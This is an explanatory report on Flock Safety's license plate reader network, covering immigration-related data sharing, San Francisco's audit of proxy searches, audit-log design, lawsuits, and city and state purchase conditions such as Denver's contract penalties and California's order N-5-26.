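### What Flock changed, and when

Flock began restricting sharing in California before the Illinois audit. In a February 2026 email to California police, Flock gave the dates and conceded that some communities' data had gone out of state (Flock Safety, 2026).

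In March 2025, Flock disabled National Lookup for all California agencies. This closed the widest route for out-of-state searches, but agencies could still use existing one-to-one links, and California officers could still run searches on behalf of someone else. A lawsuit filed in November 2026 alleges that in April 2025 the California Highway Patrol ran a search on behalf of ICE that reached the databases of 845 California agencies.

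In June 2025, Flock blocked new sharing between California agencies and agencies elsewhere and, with its customers' consent, ended the existing one-to-one links. The company says neither a local administrator nor Flock itself can now turn such sharing on. This is probably the most effective of the changes against direct searches, because it doesn't depend on what an officer types. But it can't stop a California officer from reading a result to a federal agent over the phone.

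In July 2025, Flock added a filter to searches of California cameras. If the reason given for a search contains a blocked word about immigration or reproductive health care, the search returns nothing from those cameras. By February 2026 the immigration filter also applied in Virginia, Colorado, Illinois, New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, according to Flock Safety's *Flock Aligns License Plate Reader Technology with State-Specific Legal Frameworks* (2026). Agencies in other states can choose to use the immigration filter.

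The filter stops only officers who are candid or don't know the rule, since anyone else can type "investigation". The filter may also make misuse harder to find, because researchers have detected proxy searches largely when officers wrote "ICE" in the reason field. Flock says cameras protected by the filter don't log the searches it blocks, so the agency that owns them may never learn that someone tried.

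The immigration filter protects cameras only in particular states, so continued searches for ICE don't necessarily mean that it has failed. Florida isn't one of those states, and its wildlife police ran 38 immigration searches in January 2026 that reached thousands of networks, according to *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams. New York gets only the filter for reproductive care. A report publicized by S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, found explicit searches for ICE by police in Nassau County and three other places in the state.

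In August 2025, Flock gave federal agencies their own user category and announced that it would no longer add them to statewide or nationwide lookup. A local administrator can now see that a request comes from a federal agency. The administrator can still accept it, except in states where Flock blocks this, but the label doesn't show what the agency will search for. Police in Richmond, Virginia, had agreed to share plate data with ATF, which mainly handles guns and explosives. According to Stanley, they cut off its access after learning that it had made immigration-related searches without telling the city.

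In December 2025, Flock required California officers to choose an offense from a menu based on national crime categories before they could search. This makes the logs easier to sort than free text does, but it doesn't prevent an officer from choosing an offense that isn't the real reason for the search. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that Susie O'Hara, a Santa Cruz city council member, objected that an officer could pick a more "palatable" offense to hide an immigration search.

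As a related safeguard, Virginia's law requires officers to enter a case number or a call for service along with the purpose of the search. A supervisor can look up the case and judge whether the search belonged to it, which the software can't do. The requirement is of little use where helping ICE is allowed. A Florida state trooper told the Washington Examiner that officers there enter a case number and a reason. The trooper also described running plates for ICE agents who called, if they could show a warrant for arrest or deportation (*How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*, 2026).

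### Alerts from ICE's watch list

All the filters on searches depend on someone making a search. A watch-list alert needs only a car driving past a camera.

Many police departments check passing plates against lists from the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database, to find stolen cars or missing people. One of the lists is called "Immigration Violator", and EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* reported in June 2026 that only ICE can add records to it. These records include plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. An administrator subscribes the department to the list by selecting it from a menu in Flock's settings.

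When a listed car passes, Flock alerts the local police. The company told EFF that ICE gets no alert. Local police may then call ICE or, in some places under a 287(g) agreement, stop the car themselves. In effect, ICE can use a local camera network to watch for a plate without an account, a search request or a typed reason that a filter could check. Excluding federal users from the lookups doesn't prevent this either, because the user is a local officer.

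EFF requested the settings from police around the country, and 13 agencies had answered when it published, too few to show how common it is to select ICE's list. Some had selected it and others had not. The response from police in Sparks, Nevada, shows that a department can overlook the setting. Their public web page named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use while their system was checking for cars on ICE's list.

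The state laws differ in how clearly they cover these alerts. Washington's is the clearest, since it names the databases police may compare plates with, omits ICE's list, and separately bans immigration use. Virginia allows alerts for "a person with an outstanding warrant" without specifying that a judge must have issued the warrant, so a department might argue that ICE's administrative warrants count. California's sharing rule doesn't obviously apply when a department checks its own plate data against a list, but it would apply if an officer then told ICE where the car was.

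A department can fix this by clearing one box, but EFF warns that someone can just as easily tick it again. A city would therefore have to check the setting periodically as well as read its search logs.

### Who controls the data

Flock argues that the customer owns the data and decides who sees it. Chief executive Garrett Langley said in June 2025, "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." The company also says that its technology has no hidden back door and that it can't override a local agency's refusal to work with ICE. There is a good democratic argument for this position, because communities disagree about immigration enforcement and a city council, unlike a company in Atlanta, answers to the city's voters.

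Critics reply that owning the data is of little use if the owner can't see or predict what the software does. Mountain View, for example, owned its data and had a written policy. EFF has also argued that people can get around any technical safeguard, such as by typing a vague reason. According to the University of Washington researchers, Flock is the only major company in its market that refuses to let independent security analysts test its devices.

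Flock's own fixes also weaken its claim. In March 2025 it removed National Lookup from every California agency at once, whatever the agencies preferred. That was probably the right decision, given the state's law, but it shows that the company decides which choices its customers have. SB 34 had been law for almost ten years by then, and Flock could presumably have removed the option before Mountain View's first camera went live in August 2024.

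Between the start of 2025 and February 2026, at least 30 localities turned off their Flock cameras or canceled their contracts. Flock said far more agencies were joining than leaving.

### The lawsuits against Flock

Flock had been a defendant in 23 federal lawsuits by late August 2026, most of them filed that year, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety’s License Plate Camera*. A federal court in Northern California has combined several of them into one case, which began with a proposed class action alleging that Flock violated California's law on license plate data.

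Five drivers filed a similar suit, Javorsky v. Flock, in a California state court on November 25. According to *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026), the drivers allege that a May 2025 agreement gave the Border Patrol a Flock account after the company had told police customers it had no federal contracts. They also fault Flock for letting users log in with only a password until August 2026. They want at least $2,500 per violation and an order to stop sharing California data with federal and out-of-state agencies.

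The drivers can't easily use SB 34's ban on sharing against Flock, because the ban applies to public agencies and Flock is a company. Their three claims under the act instead concern Flock's security, its privacy policy and its records of searches. Flock could argue that it only hosted the data, which the law doesn't count as sharing. That defense would be weaker if the drivers could prove that Flock itself turned on National Lookup, as Mountain View says it did. A July 2015 version of the bill (California Legislature, 2015) let people sue someone who "knowingly caused the harm", so what Flock's managers knew could also matter.

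Other suits concern how police use the network. In October, Tyler Murkerson sued Flock and a Georgia sheriff in federal court, alleging that deputies tracked his car for months while he was suing the sheriff over an arrest. He wants to represent everyone whose car Georgia police searched for without recording an investigative reason (Torpey 2026, *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*). A proposed nationwide class action in Georgia makes a broader privacy claim, according to Law360's *Cop Pitches Nationwide Class In Flock Privacy Lawsuit*.

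Unlike the state laws, a warrant requirement for searching plate histories under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would bind federal agents and every state's officers. Judges disagree about whether the amendment requires a warrant. In October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out evidence from a deputy's search that had returned a month of a driver's movements, with more than 50 sightings in several states. The deputy had no apparent reason for the search except the car's California plate. A month later Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found her reasoning unpersuasive and allowed such evidence, according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. A federal court had already ruled for the city of Norfolk, Virginia, in a challenge to its cameras, and a California trial court dismissed a suit over warrantless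 searches in San Jose (Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*).

Even if Hill's view prevails, it may help immigrants less than it helps criminal defendants. Her remedy was to exclude the evidence from a criminal case, but the Supreme Court held in INS v. Lopez-Mendoza (1984) that the government can generally use illegally obtained evidence in deportation hearings. Someone whom ICE found through a warrantless plate search might therefore win the constitutional argument and still be deported.

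## San Francisco's audit of searches made for outside agencies

Flock's blocks on out-of-state sharing can't stop an authorized California user from running a search for someone else. In May 2026, San Francisco's police found 299 such proxy searches in the audit log of their license plate readers.

The San Francisco Police Department began using Flock cameras in 2024. Between August 2024 and February 2025, federal and out-of-state agencies searched its data more than 1.6 million times, according to Maxwell (2026), in *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation*. At least 19 of those searches mentioned ICE. In September 2025, the ACLU of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote to the police chief to ask for a thorough audit and for penalties against any employee who shared plate data out of state (EFF, *Immediate Disclosure Request*,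 2025).

### The route through two intelligence centers

The police described the May 2026 check as a routine compliance audit. It showed that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC) had searched license plate data from the city's cameras for federal and out-of-state agencies, which may not receive that data under California law. NCRIC is the fusion center that sent San Francisco police a face recognition match in 2020. The police had authorized NCRIC to search the plate data and say state law allowed this.

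Flock calls NCRIC a California state agency, but NCRIC's own website describes it as part of the Department of Homeland Security's information sharing strategy, according to Local News Matters. If a fusion center receives license plate data as a California agency, only its staff can keep the data from being shared further.

When the police looked into the searches, they learned that the analysts running them came from another body, the Western States Information Network (WSIN) in Sacramento. WSIN is one of six regional centers that Congress funds through the Justice Department, as Zhou (2026), in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*, explains. It analyzes intelligence for police in western states and helps them avoid interfering with one another's investigations. NCRIC had given WSIN's analysts access during night hours. A request could therefore travel like this:

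1. An agency such as the Idaho state police asked WSIN for help with a case.
2. A WSIN analyst used the access from NCRIC to search for a plate in Flock.
3. Flock checked San Francisco's cameras and those of hundreds of other agencies at the same time.
4. The analyst could send any result to the agency that had asked.

The requesting agency didn't need a Flock account, so excluding federal and out-of-state users from the network made no difference.

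Police Chief Derrick Lew shut off NCRIC's access, began an internal review and told the city's police commission about the searches on June 17. About three dozen agencies had requested them, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service, the US Marshals and the Forest Service. The reasons ranged from homicide and the sexual assault of a minor to theft and poaching, according to a list Mission Local (2026) saw at the meeting. None of these reasons made a search lawful, because California's rule applies even to murder cases.

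The analysts said they hadn't known about the California rule, and they have since updated their policies, Mission Local reported. They may not have known, but that is a poor excuse for an organization whose job is sharing police information.

Lew emphasized that no requests came from ICE or any other part of Homeland Security, and that no search referred to immigration or reproductive care. Mission Local pointed out that the requesting agencies could have passed the data on. In 2025, for instance, the IRS gave ICE the addresses of some 47,000 people. There is no evidence that ICE received anything from these 299 searches, but such a transfer couldn't appear in San Francisco's log.

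### 299 searches out of about six million

The police said the 299 searches were 0.005% of all inquiries over roughly a year, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. That implies about six million inquiries, or some 16,000 a day. Because the police rounded the percentage, the total could be anywhere from about 5.4 to 6.6 million. Most presumably came from other police forces, since San Francisco shares its data with 319 California agencies.

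The percentage is tiny mainly because so many searches reach the city's cameras, and it includes only the proxy searches that the police recognized. The logs they checked began on May 1, 2025, so the count can't show when the practice started.

Each of the 299 requests also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, so together they should have left about 159,000 to 228,000 entries in those agencies' logs, all recording the same 299 searches. But Lew said San Francisco was the only agency to discover the problem and report it to NCRIC. If he is right, hundreds of agencies had the evidence in their logs and either didn't check or didn't recognize it.

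The police also don't know how much information left the city. Lew told the commission that they couldn't tell which queries had produced "a real hit", and therefore what NCRIC or WSIN had passed on, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*. All 299 searches might have returned nothing, or some might have returned many sightings of one car. A search that found nothing in San Francisco could still have found the car in another city.

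Flock denied that its system had failed. In a statement quoted by Piedmont Exedra, its spokesperson attributed the searches to "authorized users at a California state agency". The spokesperson told KTVU that the audit logs had let the police find the problem, and that "This is how accountability is designed to work." The police could not have found the searches without a log, but that is a weaker defense of the whole design, because the searches went on for about a year and only one agency is known to have noticed.

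The police also said that no federal or out-of-state agency had "ever" had direct access to their system. Brian Hofer, who directs the Oakland civil rights group Secure Justice, called this false and told Zhou that 3,841 agencies outside California had access in 2024 and 2025. *City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD* (Daly and Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reported that the city's Human Rights Commission later found that police had not known about a Flock setting that gave federal agencies access. The police statement may be correct about the 299 searches, but not about the system's whole history.

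### Finding a proxy search in a log

The software fills in the searching agency's name from the login, so searches that an out-of-state agency runs directly are easy to find in a log. In a proxy search, the log shows the intermediary's name, and an auditor can usually learn who wanted the search only if the person running it typed that in.

San Francisco could list the agencies and their reasons for the searches, so the analysts had probably recorded them. If the analysts thought the searches were legal, they had no motive to hide them, and the audit was therefore testing entries that were more honest than usual.

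The best-known earlier disclosure also depended on officers being candid about their reasons for searching. In 2025, anonymous researchers obtained the Flock search log of the Danville, Illinois, police through a public records request and gave it to reporters. Danville's cameras were open to nationwide searches, so the log contained entries from officers across the country. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* identified more than 4,000 lookups by local and state police that had a possible immigration focus or that officers had run for federal agencies, sometimes as an informal favor. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE", "illegal immigration" and "ICE+ERO", which refers to the agency's deportation branch. The reporters also asked police departments about the searches, because a word in a log doesn't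 prove who asked for a search or why.

A keyword search like the one that works on Danville's log would have found none of San Francisco's 299 searches, because none mentioned immigration. Both kinds of audit would probably miss an officer who runs a plate for ICE and types "investigation".

Many officers write something that vague. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the Wisconsin Examiner that in a set of 11.4 million nationwide Flock searches from a six-month period, about 14.5% had only the word "investigation" as the reason, and 22,743 had only dots. If San Francisco's six million inquiries had the same share, about 870,000 of them would say only "investigation". If one in a thousand of those was a proxy search, the audit would have missed about 870, nearly three times the 299 it found. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the total can't be estimated from the 299.

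Most vague entries are probably careless rather than deceptive. In Waukesha, Wisconsin, one officer ran nearly 400 searches with "." as the reason, and the department gave the officer extra training after the Wisconsin Examiner asked about the searches. But publicity gives officers a motive to be vague on purpose. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a Houston-area police intelligence center advised officers to be "as vague as permissible" to keep sensitive details out of public records.

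An auditor could ignore the stated reasons and check a random sample of searches against the case files. But if proxy searches are as rare as the ones San Francisco found, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including one, and the auditor would need around 60,000 entries for a 95% chance. It makes more sense to focus on the users most likely to search on behalf of other agencies, such as fusion centers and joint task forces with federal agents. A few calls to NCRIC about its night-time searches might have exposed the arrangement much sooner.

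Flock's Audit Assistance tool, launched in April 2026, flags unusual activity for a supervisor, such as one officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. Kantra (2026) reports that a Georgia sheriff credited it with exposing three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew. Marlow, of the ACLU, objects that nobody has independently evaluated the tool. Even if it detects stalking well, it may miss a proxy search, which can look like ordinary police work, with one plate, one case and a real crime. And if the warning goes to a supervisor who approved the search, it won't help the city whose cameras were searched.

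### What a useful log requires

Flock produces three versions of its search log. The activist site Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes what each contains.

| Version | Who gets it | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organization log | The agency that searched | Officer's name, plate, reason, case number and time |
| Network log | Each agency whose cameras the search covered | Searching agency, reason, case number and time, without the officer's name or the plate |
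| Public log | Anyone, if the agency publishes it | Dates, number of cameras and reasons, with details varying by agency |

The network log is the useful one when the searcher answers to another government, and the San Francisco and Danville discoveries both came from network logs.

Flock decides what goes into network logs. In December 2025 it told customers that these logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates searched or free-text reasons. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that this would "protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". If San Francisco's log changed in the same way, its auditors had less information for the last five months of the period they checked. An agency that wants to know who ran a search, and for which plate, now has to ask the agency that ran it.

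Flock had reason to worry about exposure, because several police departments had released logs without removing the license plates. The resulting public database covered more than 2.3 million plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Releasing this information could warn suspects and embarrass innocent people. But the leak came from copies given to the public, and Flock could have hidden the details in those copies while keeping them in the ones police use for audits.

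The most reliable fields are those the software fills in itself. They should include the searcher's own name and employer, so that a WSIN analyst isn't listed only as NCRIC. They should also show, as a yes or no, whether the search returned anything. That would have answered the question Lew couldn't, and it would not have stored any more of a driver's movements. It also matters that people use their own accounts, because a search run from a colleague's account is logged under the colleague's name. An article on the ACLU of Oregon's website quotes a text message in which a member of a task force with federal agents complained of losing his Flock access after someone apparently used a colleague's account to run immigration searches.

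The system should also require users to name the agency that asked for the search. Users could still lie, but it is easier to discipline someone for a false answer in a required field than for a vague one. Case numbers help only if the auditor can open the case files, because a number alone tells an outsider little and an officer can enter the wrong one.

Auditors also need a log's entries to stay the same once recorded. *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* (van Pelt, 2026) compared eight downloads of the public log for West Des Moines, Iowa, from March and April 2026. Between one download and the next, roughly 3% to 7% of the entries that should have matched had disappeared, and an equal number of new ones had replaced them. Some of the missing entries later came back. Van Pelt suggests that Flock may store entries in several places and not always retrieve all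 of them. The changes don't prove that anyone edited the log, and he hadn't confirmed the problem in network logs. Agencies can partly protect themselves by downloading their logs every month and keeping copies.

Someone outside the police also needs access to the search logs, because a department may not look for its own violations. In November 2026, Secure Justice's *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1* reviewed records from ten agencies in Northern California and found searches by out-of-state or federal agencies in nine. In Rohnert Park, these made up 665,365 of 1,924,949 searches by outside agencies, or 34.6%. The logs cover different periods, some several years long, so the figures don't measure outsiders' current access, but they do show how many searches can be logged without anyone stopping them. The tenth agency, Napa, had used Flock since 2022 but provided records only for April 2026, although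 Secure Justice had asked for 2023 through 2025.

Finally, whoever reads the log needs the power to stop the searches. San Francisco chose which agencies to share with, so Lew could end NCRIC's access without federal approval. Ending access worked quickly, but it also cut off NCRIC's lawful searches, and hundreds of other California agencies could still look up a license plate for a federal colleague.

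### The city's new rules

The Human Rights Commission reported on September 28, 2026, that the police had not violated the city's sanctuary laws, which limit help with immigration enforcement. It also recommended five changes. The finding leaves open whether the city broke the state's plate data law, which applies regardless of a search's purpose.

Mayor Daniel Lurie announced new rules the next day. Officers must connect every search to an incident number and state a reason, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*. The police will review the search logs each month, and the Department of Police Accountability, a separate city agency, will audit the system each year.

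The incident-number rule is aimed at San Francisco's own officers, who didn't run the 299 searches. Monthly reviews are more relevant. Proxy searches averaged about 25 a month, so a reviewer who knew what to look for might have caught the practice within weeks.

The change in how long Flock holds the data may matter most. Maxwell reports that the police will keep the data for 12 months but remove it from Flock's platform after 30 days, although *SFPD will now have to delete Flock data after 30 days* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) describes the change as a deletion rule. Officers will need approval from police leadership to use the older records. Outside agencies search through Flock, so they should be able to see only the most recent month unless they ask San Francisco directly. A proxy search could still locate a car but couldn't reconstruct a year of its movements in the city.

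The rules don't fully adopt the commission's recommendations. The commission wanted the police to have direct control over Flock's nationwide search feature, which the company had turned on without the police knowing. The feature is now off, but Flock still controls it. *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026) reports that a privacy advocate called the new rules "performative" and that similar existing laws had failed to prevent questionable searches.

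The only known consequence for NCRIC and WSIN is losing access to San Francisco's cameras. California can sue local agencies, and in October 2025 its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for refusing to stop sharing plate data outside the state. But San Francisco stopped the searches and disclosed them itself. Hofer told KTVU in June that his group would sue San Francisco again. A suit against the city could change who it shares data with, but it would not bind the federal and out-of-state agencies that asked for the searches.

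## Purchase conditions set by states and cities

San Francisco was Flock's customer, so it could cut off the intelligence center's searches. A state or city can also negotiate terms before it signs a contract for an AI tool, such as requiring the vendor to block certain users, keep logs or pay for a breach. It usually needs no new law to do so.

### What a buyer can demand

Courts tend to give governments more latitude as buyers than as regulators, because a company can decline a government's offer but must follow its regulations. King County exceeded that latitude when it used airport leases to stop companies from serving ICE.

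A vendor that doesn't want the sale can ignore a purchase condition, and one that accepts it can often comply by changing the product for that customer alone. Flock's immigration filter, for example, covers cameras in some states but not others. A city that bought face recognition from NEC could set terms for its own copy, but they wouldn't change what CBP does with the NEC software behind ICE's app.

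### California's order N-5-26

California has tried to use its buying power through the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30. It gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. In a certification, a vendor would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards against misuse of its technology, including:

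- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material
- models that show harmful bias, or that lack controls to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

There is no sign that vendors have to certify any of this yet. The order calls only for recommendations, which were due by July 28, on certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT*, a list that includes N-5-26, mentions no certification in force. In September Newsom signed another AI order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to N-5-26 but reports no results from it.

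NationGraph's company blog post *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* (2026) treats the standards as finished and credits them with a surge in purchasing. It counts nine AI-related requests for proposals in California in the 30 days to August 27, about three times the monthly average, but cites no published standard. The buyers it names include a city housing authority, a city building department, a county sanitation agency and San Diego's police. N-5-26 covers state contracts, so these local bodies did not have to wait for it.

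California's Executive Order N-5-26 applies only to state contracts, so it doesn't cover the plate readers that city and county police buy themselves. It also doesn't direct agencies to reopen existing contracts, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, called the order "legally modest in its ambition" in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026).

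None of the order's conditions mentions a vendor's sales to other governments. A certification might still reveal something about those sales, since a company explaining its safeguards against unlawful surveillance could describe rules it applies to every customer. But Homeland Security maintains that its methods are constitutional, so a vendor could sign the certification in good faith and keep selling to ICE.

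The order's section on contractor responsibility could reach further. It directed a third state body to recommend ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The violation apparently doesn't have to involve work for California, so a judgment over a vendor's dealings with another government might count. But such judgments take years, and a company can avoid one by settling.

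Enforcement would fall to the state. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a resident couldn't sue an agency for failing to demand a certification. If a vendor lied in a certification, the state could presumably cancel the contract or sue, but it would have to discover the lie, and the order sets up no audits.

N-5-26 also protects some vendors from federal pressure. If the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk and California's chief information security officer finds the label improper, state agencies are to get guidance on how to keep buying from it. The Bloomberg Government commentary *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* calls this the order's most consequential clause. The clause may help a vendor that refuses some federal uses of its product stay in business, but it can't stop a federal agency from buying a similar product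 elsewhere.

### Denver's $100,000 clause

Denver negotiated limits on federal access to its license plate data. Until April 2025, its police let departments across the country search that data. The DU Clarion, a student newspaper, reported roughly 600 searches marked "ICE" or "immigration" after President Trump's January inauguration, though police said the "ICE" label didn't always mean an immigration case.

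In May 2025 Denver's city council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of Flock's contract. Mayor Mike Johnston then extended it for just under $500,000, the threshold for requiring council approval, the Boulder Reporting Lab reported. That October he announced another five months at no added cost, with new restrictions. The table lists the terms reported by The Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor extends Flock contract despite privacy concerns* (2025), CBS News and the television station Denver7, with an assessment of how the city could have enforced them.

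| Term | How a breach might come to light | What could follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flock may not share Denver's data with the federal government | The city reviews the logs and sharing settings | Flock owes $100,000, and the city may end the contract |
| Other agencies must sign an agreement before they get access | The city traces a leak to the agency, which is hard if an officer passed on a result by phone | The agency loses access, and the state attorney general may prosecute |
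| Flock allows searches only for selected crimes | A reviewer compares the stated crime with the case file | The city can complain to Flock or the officer's agency |
| No federal agent may search, even one on a Denver task force | The city notices a federal user or a borrowed account | It depends on whether Flock or a police agency gave the access |

The agreements with other agencies addressed a weakness. Before them, more than 80 agencies and four FBI agents in Colorado had access to Denver's data. One of those agencies, the Loveland police, admitted letting a federal agent use its Flock portal to search on behalf of ICE, according to the ACLU of Colorado's *Flock ICE Statement* (2025). If that happened again, Loveland could lose its access, but Flock probably wouldn't owe the $100,000, because a police department would have shared the data.

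Denver's council also had trouble detecting violations because the police held the audit logs. The first search for ICE took place on June 13, 2024, but council members didn't receive the logs until July 23, 2025. The ACLU says the police and the mayor's office had withheld them for more than three months, and that the council's copies were redacted. The council had opposed the contract and had the strongest motive to look for violations, while the police wanted to keep the cameras.

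Only the city could have claimed the money. A driver whose location records reached ICE wasn't a party to the contract and probably couldn't have sued under it.

Whether $100,000 would deter Flock depends partly on how a court would count breaches. Denver7 reported that Flock would owe that sum for "any instance" of sharing. If each of 600 searches were an instance, Flock would owe $60 million. A court might not enforce that, since American courts generally accept fixed damages only when they are a reasonable estimate of the loss. If one wrong setting counted as a single instance, Flock would owe $100,000, about a fifth of what the mayor's earlier extension cost. Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. A vendor that expected the city to catch one breach in ten would expect to pay an average of $10,000 per breach.

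The clause may never have bound Flock. In February 2026 Denver's auditor, Tim O'Brien, refused to countersign the contract, citing "a risk of liability for the city", Colorado Politics (2026) reported. The campaign site Have I Been Flocked argued that Flock appeared to be running the cameras without an active contract, and that no law seemed to stop a private company from passing on the data. The site opposes Flock, and its legal claim is broad, but the auditor's refusal makes its doubt about the contract credible. If the site is right, the city couldn't collect the penalty the mayor had announced.

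Johnston dropped Flock on February 24, days after the auditor's refusal. Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026) reports that his administration planned a one-year contract with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. The new terms allow only Denver officers to access the data and require Axon to destroy it after 21 days, CBS News reported. They also bar Axon from providing data for civil immigration enforcement, abortion investigations or any use the city hasn't authorized.

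Limiting access to Denver's own officers is probably the strongest of these terms, because the city no longer has to trust dozens of other agencies. A Denver officer could still run a search for a federal colleague, and a contract can't override a valid subpoena. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that an order Johnston signed the same month bars city agencies from sharing databases with Homeland Security but makes exceptions for subpoenas, judicial warrants and court orders. The 21-day limit helps with such demands, since neither the city nor Axon can hand over deleted records.

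### Santa Cruz and the right to leave

On January 13, 2026, the city council of Santa Cruz, California, voted 6–1 to end the city's contract with Flock after reports that outside agencies had searched local license plate data on behalf of federal agencies (Santa Cruz Local, *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock*, 2026). The city stopped using the cameras immediately. The contract let it leave on 30 days' notice, according to the news site Lookout. The city therefore didn't have to prove that Flock had broken a promise, calculate damages or go to court.

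The cancellation cost Flock less than $3,000 at the contract's average rate. Lookout reported that the two-year contract was worth $48,000 and would have expired on March 27. It ended six weeks early, on February 12. Santa Cruz had eight cameras, while nearby Capitola kept 10 and Watsonville 37, according to City on Hill Press' *Santa Cruz voted to end its contract with Flock Safety* (2026). A local driver could therefore still show up in a Flock search.

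A city council has a better chance of getting oversight terms from Flock if it can credibly threaten to leave, and Flock has more reason to worry when many cities are leaving. Diaz (2026) reported in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* that dozens of cities had canceled by August 2026. That month, Oklahoma City renewed its contract but imposed new oversight on Flock for the first time, Smothers (2026) reported in *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*.

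When a city cancels its contract, its police also lose easy access to their neighbors' records. During South Pasadena's council debate, one speaker in favor of keeping the contract pointed out that many surrounding cities used Flock, LAist reported, but the city canceled. A small city may still accept weak terms to keep that access if every department in its region uses the same vendor.

Canceling a contract may not recover everything the vendor has collected. In March 2026, a Berkeley police oversight board warned that Flock's agreement gave the company a perpetual license to keep anonymized material derived from city data (City of Berkeley, 2026). Flock could also transfer the agreement to a company that acquired Flock, without Berkeley's consent. A city would need to negotiate data deletion and a veto over transfers before signing.

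Some cities have replaced Flock with another vendor, but the privacy experts Diaz interviewed said that its rivals were no better. In October 2026, Reno approved an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Cleveland's council expected to vote on December 7 on an Axon deal with new guardrails (Lewis, 2026, *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*). A long agreement that combines several products can make leaving harder, so a right to cancel the plate readers separately would be valuable.

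### Federal pressure on buyers

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws called for a federal statute that would override many of them. The order excluded some subjects from that proposal, including a state government's own procurement and use of AI. The order's other measures, such as a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, have no such exception.

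An executive order can't override state law by itself, and Congress had not passed a statute that did so by September 2026, when Newsom complained in N-9-26 of "inaction by Congress". If Congress later adopts the proposal with its exception, purchase conditions will become more important, because a state might lose its power to put duties on every AI vendor but keep its power to set terms for what it buys. The exception refers only to state governments, so cities would want the final wording to mention them.

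Members of Congress have also pressured individual governments. On May 20, 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee wrote to six officials in Denver and Boulder County, arguing that refusing to help ICE endangered the public and obstructed federal law (House Judiciary Committee, *Chairmen Jordan, McClintock, and Rep. Evans Demand Information on Sanctuary Policies*, 2026).

In a letter to Boulder's police, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) demanded all documents about the department's decision to turn off Flock's national lookup in June 2025. It also asked for records of federal agencies' earlier searches. In its letter to Denver's police, the committee (2026) wrote about ICE's requests to hold people in custody and didn't mention plate readers, although Denver had dropped Flock three months earlier.

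None of the three Boulder County agencies released documents by the June 3 deadline, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The district attorney questioned the committee's authority but offered to comply if it extended the deadline and paid for staff time. The letters were requests, and even a subpoena for records wouldn't force Boulder to reopen its data. But answering a request or subpoena takes staff time, which may discourage smaller cities from changing their settings. The Boulder agencies also replied that most of the policies the committee objected to were state laws, a defense that isn't available to a city whose policies are set only by its own contract.

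### Market size and joint purchasing

Bloomberg Government's commentary argues that AI vendors can't afford to walk away from California. That is plausible for a vendor that hopes to sell software to dozens of state departments, but less so for one that earns most of its money from federal agencies. The first kind of vendor may also find it easier to adopt one policy for all its customers.

A large state can also test products, pay specialists to negotiate, and exclude a dishonest vendor from all its contracts. Santa Cruz was paying Flock an average of $24,000 a year, and hiring a specialist lawyer to rewrite the vendor's standard terms could cost much of that. A small city's main advantage is that it can end a contract quickly.

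States can use their buying power to help small cities, as Virginia does by approving license plate reader systems for police in the state. A small town there gets limits on data sharing that it would have struggled to negotiate alone. California's order has no comparable rule for local police.

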